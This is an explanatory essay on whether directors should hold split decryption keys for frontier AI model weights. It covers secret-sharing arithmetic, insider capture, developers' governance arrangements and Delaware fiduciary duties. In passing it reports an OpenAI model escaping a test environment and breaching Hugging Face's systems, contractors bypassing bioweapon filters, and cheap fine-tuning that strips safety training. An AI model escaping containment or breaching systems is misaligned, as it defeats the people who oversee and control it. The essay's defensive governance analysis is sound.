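# Should Company Directors Hold the Keys to Frontier AI Models?

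## What is a key share, and what would a director do with one?

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable AI systems of its day. Training one produces a very large file of numbers, the model's weights, and anyone with a copy of that file and enough computers can run the model. A developer can encrypt the file so that nobody can read it without a key. It can also split the key into pieces, called key shares, and give them to different people, the keyholders, so that several of them must act together to open the file. The number of shares needed to rebuild the key is the threshold, written "k of n". In a 2-of-3 arrangement, any two of the three shares are enough.

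A company that splits a key has to decide whom to trust with the pieces, and its board of directors is one option. Stockholders own the company and ordinarily elect the board. The board has legal authority over the company, and it hires and can fire the chief executive, who runs the business with the other executives and often sits on the board too. Some AI developers have a further layer. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has a nonprofit parent, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that Anthropic briefs on the risks of its models. Hardly anything has been written specifically about giving directors key shares, so most of the case for and against it is inferred from cryptography, corporate law and the record of boards under pressure.

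### Why one copy is enough

A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original working, so the owner may never notice. Anthropic worries that much of its protection would not carry over to the copy. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the safeguards the company introduced with Claude Opus 4, including separate models that screen conversations and block help with biological weapons, and monitoring that looks for abuse afterwards. The screening and monitoring work only when Anthropic runs the model, so someone running stolen weights on other machines would avoid both.

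A model trained to refuse dangerous requests keeps that training when its weights are copied, but the training is easy to remove. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites a finding by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, that a few dozen training examples can remove such safeguards in minutes. Gomes also cites an experiment in which researchers broke a model's safety training with ten examples for less than 20 cents. They did this without the weights, using OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which trains a model further on a customer's own examples. Locking up the weights therefore blocks only one route to misuse, though it is the one where the developer has no later chance to intervene.

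The one physical obstacle is the size of the weights, which run to several terabytes for a large model. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. At 10 megabytes a second, a two-terabyte file would take more than two days to get out. That may be long enough for a security team to notice, if no insider has lifted the limit.

### Theft by outsiders and capture by insiders

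Outsiders who might want the weights range from opportunistic criminals to states. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary of a report that the security company's chief executive wrote with the research organisation RAND, identifies 38 distinct ways to attack them. An AI model can also be the attacker. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced changes to its safety practices in August 2026 after one of its unreleased models breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

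The other danger is insider capture, in which executives, investors or staff gain sole control of a model that was meant to be under shared control. The fullest account is *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), by three researchers at the research organisation Forethought. It examines how one person or a small group could use advanced AI to seize a state. Someone attempting this would ordinarily need soldiers, officials and engineers, any of whom could refuse or reveal the plan, but AI that outperforms human experts could replace them. A chief executive might demand exclusive access to the newest system on grounds of security or productivity, or have it build successors that are secretly loyal to that executive. The scenario depends on AI well beyond what existed when the paper was written, in April 2025.

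They argue that the most serious security threat comes from insiders, above all senior executives who already have wide permissions or can demand them, so security measures must withstand "even the most senior insiders". For versions of a model without safeguards, they suggest monitoring access or requiring permission from several people. To distribute authority, they recommend "strong, independent boards with oversight authority". They also include board members among those who should have access to an AI's strategic abilities when the company cannot release those abilities to the public.

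One objection is that an executive powerful enough to be dangerous could also remove the safeguards. Davidson and colleagues concede that a leader could remove many of them, but argue that leaders may be opportunists who would consider seizing power only if they already had the means, and that dismantling a well-justified safeguard is awkward and visible. This is plausible, but it is a conjecture about motives, and it applies better to a safeguard that takes several people to dismantle than to one the executive can switch off alone.

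Their proposals do not go as far as giving directors keys. They include permission from several people as a security technique and a strong board as a matter of governance, but do not connect the two. Someone could accept all of them and still want security staff to give the permissions, with the board supervising from a distance.

### How to split a key

The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. It relies on the fact that it takes two points to determine a straight line.

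Suppose the key is the number 5, and the company wants three shares of which any two will rebuild it. It picks another number at random, say 3, and uses it as the slope of a line:

f(x) = 5 + 3x (modulo 11)

"Modulo 11" means keeping only the remainder after division by 11, much as a clock face keeps only the remainder after division by 12. The secret is the height of the line at x = 0. The shares are its heights at x = 1, 2 and 3:

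- f(1) = 8
- f(2) = 11, which leaves 0
- f(3) = 14, which leaves 3

The company gives one keyholder the pair (1, 8), another (2, 0) and the third (3, 3), then destroys its record of the line and the key.

The holders of (1, 8) and (2, 0) can work out the secret together. Between x = 1 and x = 2 the height changes by 0 − 8 = −8, which is 3 modulo 11, so the slope is 3. The secret is the height at x = 0, one step back from x = 1, so it is 8 − 3 = 5. The holders of (1, 8) and (3, 3) can do the same. Their heights differ by 3 − 8 = −5, which is 6 modulo 11, over two steps, so the slope is again 3 and the secret again 5. The holders of (2, 0) and (3, 3) get a slope of 3 directly, and subtracting it twice from 0 gives −6, which is 5 modulo 11.

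The holder of (1, 8) alone knows only that the line has height 8 at x = 1. Every possible secret is consistent with that:

| If the secret were | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the slope would be | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 9 |

Because the company drew the slope at random from all eleven values, each column is equally likely, and a lone keyholder learns nothing about the secret, however fast their computer is. The draw has to include 0, because otherwise the holder of an 8 could rule out 8 as the secret. Real keys are far larger numbers, up to 78 digits in a common standard, and the modulus is a prime number larger still. For a threshold of three, the company uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine. A threshold of k requires a curve of degree k − 1.

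The arithmetic of splitting a key is safe, but creating and using the key are riskier. Whoever creates the key before splitting it could keep a copy. In the simplest version, a machine also reassembles the whole key when it is needed, and whoever controls that machine can keep it. Threshold decryption avoids reassembling the key by having each keyholder do part of the unlocking, but a company has to choose to build it.

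A keyholder can also cheat. If the holder of (2, 0) submits a 1 instead of the 0, the sum is 4, the file stays locked, and the arithmetic doesn't show who lied. Unless the scheme includes a way to check shares, a director could refuse a request while appearing to grant it.

### Which events a share can govern

A key share gives a director a say only in whether the model's encrypted weights can be decrypted, and much of what goes wrong with AI models happens elsewhere. To serve customers, a developer has to decrypt the weights and load them onto its servers, and from then on the keyholders have no say. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential that lets software send requests to a model. They used Anthropic models outside their assigned work,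 and their access lasted several weeks. For about two of those weeks, it included Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, running without the filters that block dangerous biology. Nobody took any weights. Giving every director a key share would have made no difference, because the model was already in service.

Copies raise a similar problem. If the keyholders open a stored model for a legitimate test and an engineer quietly keeps a copy, the keyholders can't get that copy back. The company can change the key, but the new key locks only the company's own file. A share is therefore most useful before the first opening, and each lawful opening makes it less useful because someone could keep a copy.

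Encryption by itself also doesn't protect a model from tampering. In a policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) counts both the theft and the malicious modification of weights as critical safety incidents, but key shares mainly address theft. To detect tampering, Davidson and colleagues suggest taking a digital fingerprint of the weights right after training, keeping it in several safe places and regularly checking the weights against it.

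All this suggests using shares only for a few rare events. Engineers load weights onto servers all day, so asking directors for their shares each time would be unworkable. Exporting the weights is a better candidate. Anthropic, for instance, offers Claude Opus 4.6 through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as its own, so decisions to send a model outside the company presumably arise with each major release, and busy outside directors could keep up with that. Opening a stored copy, such as a backup or a model the company has decided not to release, is rarer still.

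Using a version without safeguards also belongs on the list. Developers keep such versions to measure the worst a model can do, and a company can store them under a split key. But staff who are free to fine-tune an ordinary version can make a new one, and Davidson and colleagues say that defending against this needs more research. They also mention a simpler precaution of making such a version only when a particular test calls for it and perhaps deleting it afterwards.

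The remaining event is a change to the list of keyholders. If one executive can add names or lower the threshold, that executive can bypass the lock, so the keyholders themselves have to approve such changes.

A director's part in such a scheme would be modest and occasional. The director would keep the share on a small hardware device. A request would arrive with the name of the model, the destination, the purpose and a time limit. The director would ask questions, perhaps call another keyholder, and then either use the device or leave it in the drawer. Holding a share gives nobody the ability to run the model, read the weights or give orders to staff. What it adds to a director's existing position is a refusal with physical effect. Boards already have, or can obtain, an approval right, meaning a legal power to refuse an action with no technical lock behind it. An executive who controls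 the servers can defy an approval right and face the consequences later. The same executive cannot defy a missing share, as long as too few of the other keyholders are willing to help. (Enough refusals together can also freeze a model that the company has every right to use.)

### What developers say about approval by several people

Under the two-party control Anthropic described in May 2025, any employee who needs access to the weights must authenticate with a physical security key, give a justification and get authorization from a second party at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic describes the second party as a second employee, which leaves no obvious place for a director from outside the company. Anthropic says an automated system enforces the permission, and it does not mention splitting a key into pieces.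 The stated purpose of the control is to make the compromise of one account less likely to expose the weights.

That is a sensible purpose against outsiders. Insider capture is harder to prevent, because two engineers who answer to the same chief executive may protect the weights no better than one if the order comes from the top. In both documents, Anthropic openly places sophisticated insiders outside the scope of its security standard, defining them as people who have lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. That definition covers every employee entitled to file a request under two-party control. Such an employee would still need a colleague's approval, but Anthropic does not claim that its defences would stop that person. According to the change log for Anthropic's safety policy, a revision in May 2025 widened the exclusion from "highly sophisticated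 state-compromised insiders" to sophisticated insiders in general.

Anthropic's safety rules require directors to read and approve documents. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July, the chief executive and a designated safety officer approve the company's regular risk reports and then pass them to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The board and the Trust must give explicit approval only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models already create much of the risk. The board also approves changes to the policy, in consultation with the Trust. None of these approval rights requires a director to be involved when an employee accesses the model weights.

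OpenAI has published less about who approves what. In May, OpenAI (2026) issued a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, it covers encryption of unreleased weights, in storage and in transit, and approval by several parties for sensitive actions. Blockport does not report who the parties are or whether moving weights counts as a sensitive action. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its main safety document, executives accept or reject safeguards recommended by an internal group, and a board committee oversees those decisions without holding a key. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*, so these roles may change.

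A broader study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), graded the published safety frameworks of twelve developers against 65 criteria and found independent oversight largely absent. The median score for risk governance was 20 percent, and seven of the twelve developers scored zero on internal audit. Probably few developers, then, have gone as far as giving directors a technical role. Some may have, since the study graded written commitments and a company might well keep its key arrangements secret.

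Developers can mostly revise whatever they publish. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, describes the industry's security commitments as voluntary and inconsistent from one company to the next. The law has begun to make them slightly more binding. Stelling and colleagues note that a developer in California can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though it remains unclear what counts as a violation.

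Anthropic recommends that the whole AI industry adopt controls, monitoring and internal barriers strong enough to stop staff, "up to and including the company's CEO", from getting around a company's rules on the use of its own models. The recommendation applies once AI can do the work of a company's research staff or dramatically speed up progress in AI. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic says automation on roughly that scale is plausible as soon as early 2027. It says it cannot commit to the industry-wide recommendations on its own, and it does not specify who would operate a control that binds the chief executive, a gap that directors might fill.

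## Why consider directors, and can they judge a request?

A control that binds the chief executive must be operated by someone the chief executive can't fire. That rules out security staff and all other employees. Directors qualify, at least on paper, because the chief executive legally works for them.

### The case for directors

A company's board already has legal authority over what the company owns, and a frontier developer's weights are among its most valuable assets. At OpenAI, the nonprofit parent controls the business, which is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside stockholders' financial interests. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that tracks the promises OpenAI made to the attorneys general of California and Delaware when it restructured in October 2025, reports that the business needs the nonprofit's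 written approval before it sells or merges material assets. A director with a key share would be using authority the board already has, whereas an outsider, such as a university or a retired judge, could get that authority only by contract.

The board can also dismiss the chief executive. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified in May 2026 in *Musk v. Altman*, OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk's suit against the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that Schizer called choosing and evaluating the chief executive a particularly important responsibility of a nonprofit's board, and said that a board may dismiss one who is not advancing the mission. (Musk's lawyers were paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, but this part of his evidence is hardly controversial.) This power makes it easier for directors to refuse a chief executive's request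 than it is for employees, whom the chief executive can fire.

If the chief executive wants a copy of the weights by Friday, a director is also entitled to ask why, whereas an engineer has little standing to do so. Directors' names are public, so a regulator or a court knows whom to question afterwards. Most of them don't work for management, and Not For Private Gain notes that Altman is the only member of OpenAI's boards who is an employee or manager.

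Giving directors key shares would strengthen all this, since an executive can defy an approval right but can't unlock a model without the required shares. If directors held enough of them, any argument over sending a model to a partner's data centre would have to happen before the model left.

One objection is that opening a file for a particular purpose looks like running the organisation, whereas in Schizer's own account a board oversees the people who run it. A director who approved an export in March is also badly placed to investigate in June whether the company should have made it. These would be serious problems if directors approved requests every week, but they seem tolerable for a few decisions a year, since boards already approve mergers and large loans and answer for them later.

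### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

The closest thing to a trial of the idea is a committee of OpenAI's nonprofit board. The committee holds no keys, but it can stop a release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, described four members, including Kolter and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had commanded US Cyber Command. Altman had left the committee the year before. Kolter is on the nonprofit's board, not the company's, but he can attend all the company's board meetings and see the information its board gets about AI safety decisions. He expected the committee to consider the security of model weights, among other subjects.

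The committee's powers come partly from contract. Not For Private Gain describes a right to approve the company's actions "relating to safety and security", including the power to require safeguards and halt releases. The company's own directors may consider only its mission when deciding such matters. OpenAI has not published the contract or explained how it interprets "relating to safety and security", so outsiders can't tell whether moving a model's weights to another company would need the committee's approval.

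In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, added Paul Christiano, who had worked at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A professor of machine learning, a former head of Cyber Command and a government AI specialist could all follow a technical argument about where a model's weights should go. Few boards could find three such people, so a favourable verdict on this committee wouldn't necessarily apply to directors elsewhere.

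When O'Brien asked whether the committee had ever halted a release, Kolter declined to answer, citing confidentiality. He said more in court in May 2026. According to the transcript quoted in Not For Private Gain, the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and on many other occasions its questions and requests for data had held up a model before the final review. Kolter testified that there had been no pushback.

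These two cases are decent evidence that part-time directors can form a view about a model and that managers will act on it. They are weaker evidence that directors need a key share, because management complied both times and a key share would have changed nothing. Two cases can't show whether management will always comply or complied only because the delays were tolerable, and nobody outside knows how long the delays lasted or what the company lost by them.

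Keys would also add little to the committee's main power, its right to approve or block a release. Staff test a model for weeks before its release review, so by then engineers have already decrypted the weights and the keyholders can no longer withhold them.

The delays that came from questions may be the better model for a keyholder. A director doesn't need to be certain that the request is dangerous to withhold the share until someone produces the test results.

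In September 2026, the coalition Not For Private Gain raised doubts about whether the committee has the means to ask good questions. All the committee's members are part-time. The coalition found no public evidence that the nonprofit has any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although it has hired people for grantmaking. The company must give the nonprofit the people and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, but the agreement requiring this is secret. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization".

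Kolter said in court that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI, according to The Verge's *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026). But they work for the company, and so ultimately for Altman. The committee may well borrow some of them, and it could have help that isn't publicly known. Still, Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy nonprofit Encode, told O'Brien in 2025 that the arrangement gave grounds for cautious optimism if the committee could hire staff. Ten months later, he co-signed the coalition's complaint that the committee had no visible staff.

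A director's judgment also depends on what the committee is told. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that the models that broke into Hugging Face's systems had first escaped a test environment. Not For Private Gain leaves open whether anyone had told the committee about earlier containment failures, or whether it had any part in the decisions that followed them. OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee the investigation, but the period before the incident matters more for a keyholder. A director who knew nothing of those earlier failures would have had no reason to hesitate over a request to open another model for the same kind of test.

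### What directors hear from management

Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023, testified that she learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter. She was not surprised, according to Lopatto's (2026) trial coverage for The Verge: "I was used to the board not being very informed about things." Toner concluded that Altman was not motivated to help the board do its job. According to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026), the launch was one example of what she described as a wider pattern of secrecy and resistance to oversight. Natasha McCauley, another former director, testified that the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us".

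Toner and McCauley had both voted to dismiss Altman, and the jury sided with OpenAI, as KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported, so their reading of Altman's motives should be discounted somewhat. The point about ChatGPT is narrower and easier to believe. It is also a useful test of key shares, which would not have helped. Launching a chatbot on a model that is already running requires no decryption, so directors who held key shares would still have learned of the launch from Twitter.

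Holding shares of the key guarantees that directors hear about any event that requires it, because nobody, including management, can open the stored file without asking enough of them. This benefit doesn't depend on the directors' judgement. A director who approves every request still learns how many there were and where the weights went, if the requests are truthful.

It is harder to establish whether they are truthful. Some of what a director needs to know is plain fact: which model is in the file, where it is going, who will have access, and whether the company has run the tests its own policy requires. A banker can understand the answers as well as a computer scientist can. But any director will rely on the company's experts to judge whether the model is dangerous. Toner told the court that making AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry", with no clear-cut way to test for safety.

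*What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) showed how this could go wrong at OpenAI. One team looked for dangerous capabilities in new models and reported to an internal advisory group, which decided whether to raise its findings with the company's leaders and the board. The group could recommend doing nothing if it thought a risk wasn't a real problem. The chief executive appointed the group in consultation with the board. To check the chief executive, the board therefore depended on information from people the chief executive had chosen.

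Caputo borrowed the remedy from American government agencies such as the Federal Reserve, whose leaders the president can't remove at will. The board would ratify appointments to the safety groups, and a separate fund would pay for their work. Members would be protected from dismissal and would report directly to the board. OpenAI's arrangements have since changed. The campaign site *OpenAI Report Card* lists Preparedness, the team that did the testing, among four safety teams the company has dissolved. That rather strengthens Caputo's argument for protecting such teams, since a director who relied on this one would have had to find another source of information.

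### A chief executive with an AI adviser

Management might also have less reason to confide in directors as AI improves. The economists Ferreira and Li (2026) worked this out in *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom*, using a mathematical model of a company with owners, a chief executive and a board.

The owners first choose a board and a bonus that the chief executive gets if a project succeeds. Boards differ in how likely they are to turn out "tough", meaning willing to replace a weak chief executive. The chief executive then finds a project and learns whether she can assess it. If she can, she does so herself; otherwise, she may ask the board, which knows more. But asking reveals that she couldn't assess the project, and a tough board will then replace her because an average newcomer would probably do better.

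Ferreira and Li illustrate this with an example in which a successful project is worth 1 and keeping her job is worth 0.048 to the chief executive. With the board's help, a project succeeds 60 percent of the time. Without AI, the owners' best choice is a bonus of 0.04 and a board that is tough half the time. A chief executive who asks for help can then expect 0.6 × 0.04 from the bonus and 0.5 × 0.048 from the chance of keeping her job, for a total of 0.048. If she keeps quiet, the project fails but she is certain to keep her job, which is also worth 0.048, so with the same bonus a tougher board would lead her to keep quiet.

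Now she gets an AI system that she can consult in private and that solves one in five of the problems she can't. Keeping quiet has become the better choice:

| | If she asks the board | If she keeps quiet |
|---|---|---|
| No AI; board tough 50% of the time; bonus 0.040 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| AI; same board and bonus | 0.048 | 0.056 |
| AI; board tough 28% of the time; bonus 0.033 | 0.055 | 0.055 |

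To get her talking again, the owners choose a friendlier board. If her bonus stayed the same, the board could be tough a third of the time and she would still talk. But her job is now safer, so the owners can pay her a smaller bonus. That makes the board's help worth less to her, so the board has to be friendlier still, and is tough only about 28 percent of the time. As the last row of the table shows, she confides in the board again, but the board is much less likely to act on what it hears.

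So in the model, the chief executive hides nothing, but the owners accept weaker oversight in exchange for her openness, and weak chief executives stay longer. This happens even if she never consults the AI, because having the option is enough. Giving the board AI too repairs part of the damage, but if the technology improves both sides' abilities equally, the board still ends up weaker than it was before either had AI.

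Ferreira and Li's model is purely theoretical, with a single director and two periods, and they present its results as predictions for others to test. Its assumption that the board gives better advice than AI looks shaky for AI developers in particular, and if it fails, the chief executive stops asking the board altogether. The head of a frontier developer can consult the company's best AI model, perhaps before its release, while an outside director may have no more access than a paying customer. Not For Private Gain calls for OpenAI to disclose whether the committee can use the company's own technology, and Ferreira and Li's model gives a reason to care about the answer.

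Key shares would change this relationship in one respect, because an AI system can replace a director's advice but not a director's share. A chief executive who needs the file opened would have to go to the board no matter how capable her AI system is. But she would need only the directors' shares, not their opinions, so she would have an incentive to tell them just enough to get the shares. And if requests kept stalling, whoever picks the directors would be tempted to pick agreeable ones, which is also how oversight weakens in Ferreira and Li's model.

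### Auditors who report to the board

Directors could instead get their facts from someone who doesn't depend on the chief executive's goodwill. Companies listed on stock exchanges routinely have such people, called internal auditors, who check whether the company's controls work and report directly to the board. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI developers could use them. Auditors could examine the models, the systems around them (including access controls, logs and the protection of weights) or how the company makes decisions, such as who can halt a release and who can override a control. A chief auditor would propose a work plan and the board would approve it.

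Nobody has described auditors working for directors who hold keys, but they would suit the role. Before a director uses a share, an auditor could confirm that the file is the model named in the request, that it is going to the stated destination and that the tests took place. Afterwards, the auditor could check that temporary copies are gone. The auditor could do all this without deciding whether the model is safe.

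Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that auditors who see logs and infrastructure are a security risk, because they add to the number of people with sensitive access. They favour a chief auditor inside the company who brings in outside specialists and gives them access in tiers. They also cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so a yearly audit would miss about three releases between visits. Directors with keys would need the faster kind of audit, in which auditors review a single decision at short notice.

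In Ferreira and Li's model, the chance that a board will discover a problem on its own doesn't change the chief executive's willingness to share it. If the board discovers the problem, she is in the same position as if she had confessed, and if it doesn't, the problem stays hidden. She therefore loses nothing by concealing it. A penalty for proven concealment would change that, but Ferreira and Li rule it out because the problems chief executives bring to boards are too complicated to define in a contract beforehand.

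A key request is much simpler than a business strategy, because the weights either went to the data centre named on the form or they didn't. A company could write into an executive's contract that a false statement on a request is grounds for dismissal, and an auditor could establish whether the executive had made one. So auditing should do more good here than in the situation Ferreira and Li had in mind.

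Few developers seem ready for it, since Stelling and colleagues gave seven of twelve a zero for internal audit. There are some signs of progress. Gomez and colleagues note that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which many developers have signed, requires companies to assign responsibility for checking how they manage the gravest risks and to report the results to the board or its equivalent. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* says that in November 2026 four outside organisations (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) began evaluating the company's models, safeguards and monitoring from within. If their findings go straight to the Safety and Security Committee, directors will have a source of information that doesn't depend on Altman.

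### Outside jobs and customers

Directors who don't work for management usually work for another organization. In July 2026 OpenAI appointed David Vélez, who founded and runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, chairman and chief executive of the bank BNY, to both the nonprofit's board and the company's (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). Not For Private Gain points out that both banks are large enough customers for OpenAI to feature on its website.

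*OpenAI Report Card*, a site that campaigns against OpenAI's current structure, lists closer ties and presents them as a pattern of self-dealing. Taylor runs Sierra, an OpenAI business partner. Adam D'Angelo, another director, holds equity in Cerebras, with which OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract about two months after the restructuring. Even without self-dealing, such ties would be a problem for a keyholder. If a request involved sending weights to Cerebras, D'Angelo's decision could affect the value of his stake, so he ought to step aside. In a 3-of-5 scheme, two such withdrawals would leave three keyholders, all of whom would have to agree. A company would therefore need to issue more key shares than the threshold alone suggests.

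Directors with ties to customers or suppliers mostly stand to gain when a model ships, so their most likely fault as keyholders is approving too easily. Directors with ties to a competitor might refuse too easily, and they might also reveal secrets. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* described trial evidence that Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, acted as a go-between for Musk and OpenAI's leaders until Musk started a rival AI company in 2023. OpenAI's leaders knew about some of that contact because they were part of it. But a director in such a position who held a key share would receive requests naming unreleased models, their destinations and their dates. A competitor would learn a good deal from those requests alone, even though one share can't open the weights.

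### Availability, theft and blackmail

A director who runs a bank can't also be on call for an AI company. This hardly matters for an export planned weeks ahead, but it does matter if, say, an attack wipes the company's servers and the only remaining copy of a model is in an encrypted backup.

Imagine that each of five directors has a 70 percent chance of responding within an hour, independently of the others, and that three shares open the file. The chance that at least three respond is

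10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

The terms are the chances of exactly three, four and five responses, and the 10 and the 5 count the ways to choose who responds. About one emergency in six would have to wait. If each director were 90 percent reliable, the chance of at least three responses would rise to 99 percent. With only three directors and a threshold of three, 70 percent reliability would give 34 percent. Directors are also less independent than the formula assumes, because they take holidays at the same time and may be on the same flight to a board meeting. Mixing directors with security staff who work in shifts would help, but would hand some of the shares back to people who answer to the chief executive.

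The same arithmetic makes theft harder. If each of five directors had an independent 10 percent chance of losing control of a share in a given year, the chance that three or more did so would be under 1 percent, compared with 10 percent for a key held by one person. The thief would also need the encrypted file. Again, the danger is a weakness common to all the shares. If one office at the company sets up all five devices, an executive attempting insider capture would target that office first.

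Companies list their directors on their websites, which makes keyholders easier to find, both for a court that wants to question them and for a criminal who wants to threaten them. Security staff can hold key shares anonymously. The company could keep secret which directors hold key shares, but it would lose some of the accountability that made directors attractive.

A blackmailer could threaten directors either to get a file opened or to keep it closed. To get it opened, the blackmailer would have to coerce enough directors to reach the threshold, or coerce some and deceive the rest, and any of them might raise the alarm. In a 3-of-5 scheme, keeping it closed takes three refusals, the same as the number of approvals needed to open it, but a coerced refusal is harder to detect. Directors are supposed to refuse sometimes, and when one says "I'm not satisfied with the test results," colleagues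 can't easily tell whether the director means it. Requiring written reasons would at least give an auditor something to check.

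## What do a director's legal duties require, and can one director refuse?

Directors must answer for their decision whether they grant a request or refuse it, even if they refuse honestly. The rules come mostly from the state where the company incorporated, which for OpenAI and many other large American companies is Delaware. The Delaware legislature writes the corporation statute, and the Court of Chancery, whose judges sit without juries, hears most of the disputes. Neither appears to have dealt with a director who holds part of a decryption key, so we have to infer how the rules apply to key shares, and some of these inferences are less certain than others.

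### Care, loyalty and the business judgment rule

Every director owes the company a duty of care and a duty of loyalty. Care means finding out whatever important information is reasonably available before deciding, and then acting as a sensible person would. A director who releases a key share without asking where the weights are going may breach this duty. Loyalty means acting in good faith for the company and not for oneself or somebody else, so a director may breach it by releasing a key share because he owns part of the organization receiving the weights.

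As Vice Chancellor Cook (2026) explained in *Drakes Landing Associates L.P. vs Tilden Park Capital Management L.P*, Delaware judges distinguish between what directors ought to do and how strictly a court will review what they did. Under the business judgment rule, which applies to most decisions, the court presumes that the directors informed themselves and acted in good faith, and it won't substitute its own view of what would have been wise. A plaintiff who alleges carelessness has to show gross negligence, which in Delaware is close to recklessness. The court reviews decisions more strictly when directors sell control of the company, and most strictly when a conflict of interest has tainted the decision.

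Section 141(e), in the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, softens the duties further by fully protecting directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers, or from experts whom the company chose with reasonable care. A keyholder who releases a share in good-faith reliance on the security chief's report is therefore well protected, even if the report turns out to be wrong.

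Section 102(b)(7), in the Delaware Code's *Formation* subchapter, also lets a company put an exculpation clause in its charter, the founding document it files with the state. Directors who breach only the duty of care then owe no damages. The clause can't excuse disloyalty, bad faith, a knowing violation of the law or an improper personal benefit. It protects only against damages, so a court could still forbid a transfer. For officers, the clause doesn't cover claims by the company or by stockholders suing on its behalf. A chief executive who carelessly misstated the destination on a key request could therefore owe the company damages, while a careless director would not.

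### One request, four boards

Suppose management wants to copy the full weights of its best model to a large investor's data centre. The deal would earn the company $2 billion. The data centre is less secure than the company's own, and the security staff think using it would add two percentage points to the chance somebody steals the weights. A theft would cost the company $20 billion and do $200 billion of harm to everyone else. These numbers are imaginary, and nobody could estimate the harm to everyone else with much confidence, but they help show how boards differ.

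The extra risk costs the company 0.02 × $20 billion = $0.4 billion on average, so its stockholders net $1.6 billion. It costs everyone else 0.02 × $200 billion = $4 billion on average.

| Board | Does the $1.6 billion count? | Does the $4 billion count? | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Delaware company | Yes | Only if the harm comes back to hurt the company | Approve |
| PBC | Yes | Yes | Either |
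| OpenAI's PBC, on a safety or security question | No | Yes | Refuse, unless the deal itself serves the mission |
| Nonprofit | Only as money for the mission | Yes | Probably refuse |

The directors of an ordinary company must try to increase its long-run value for stockholders, and may consider other people's interests only as a means to that end. The $4 billion matters to them only to the extent that it comes back to the company as lawsuits, lost customers or new regulation. They should approve the deal on these numbers, but a board that refused would probably be legally safe too. It could say that a theft might ruin the company, and a judge would not second-guess a debatable estimate. The directors would invite legal trouble only if they announced that they were sacrificing the stockholders to protect the public.

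Stockholders could sue the directors over either answer, usually on the company's behalf. People harmed by a stolen model could not sue the directors, who owe them no fiduciary duty, but they might sue the company for negligence after the harm occurred. A stockholder suing over a disinterested decision would have to overcome the business judgment rule, and even then the exculpation clause would bar damages for carelessness.

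A conflict of interest would strengthen the suit. Fan and Nguyen (2025) note in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* that venture investors in a startup usually take seats on its board, so a director chosen by an investor may well vote on a deal between the company and that investor. Section 144 protects such a deal from challenge over the director's conflict if the board knows the material facts and a majority of its disinterested members approve the deal in good faith and without gross negligence. Further conditions apply if the investor controls the company.

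### What a public benefit corporation must balance

A PBC's directors have to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in the charter. Section 365(a), in the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, doesn't specify how much weight each should get. Directors could approve the investor's request because $1.6 billion would pay for a lot of public benefit, or refuse it because strangers would bear most of the risk.

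Section 365(b) protects informed, disinterested directors whichever way they decide, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve the decision. The *Drakes Landing* case shows how much discretion this gives them. MPower, a PBC that lends to international students, urgently needed cash. Two of its lenders offered $20 million on terms that also let them turn nearly $109 million of the company's debt into stock. They would pay $2.25 a share, although a 2021 financing round had valued the stock at $15.50, and their holding would rise from about a quarter of the company to nearly 85 percent. Owners of more than half the stock objected in writing and asked for a vote. A committee of three independent directors approved the deal without one.

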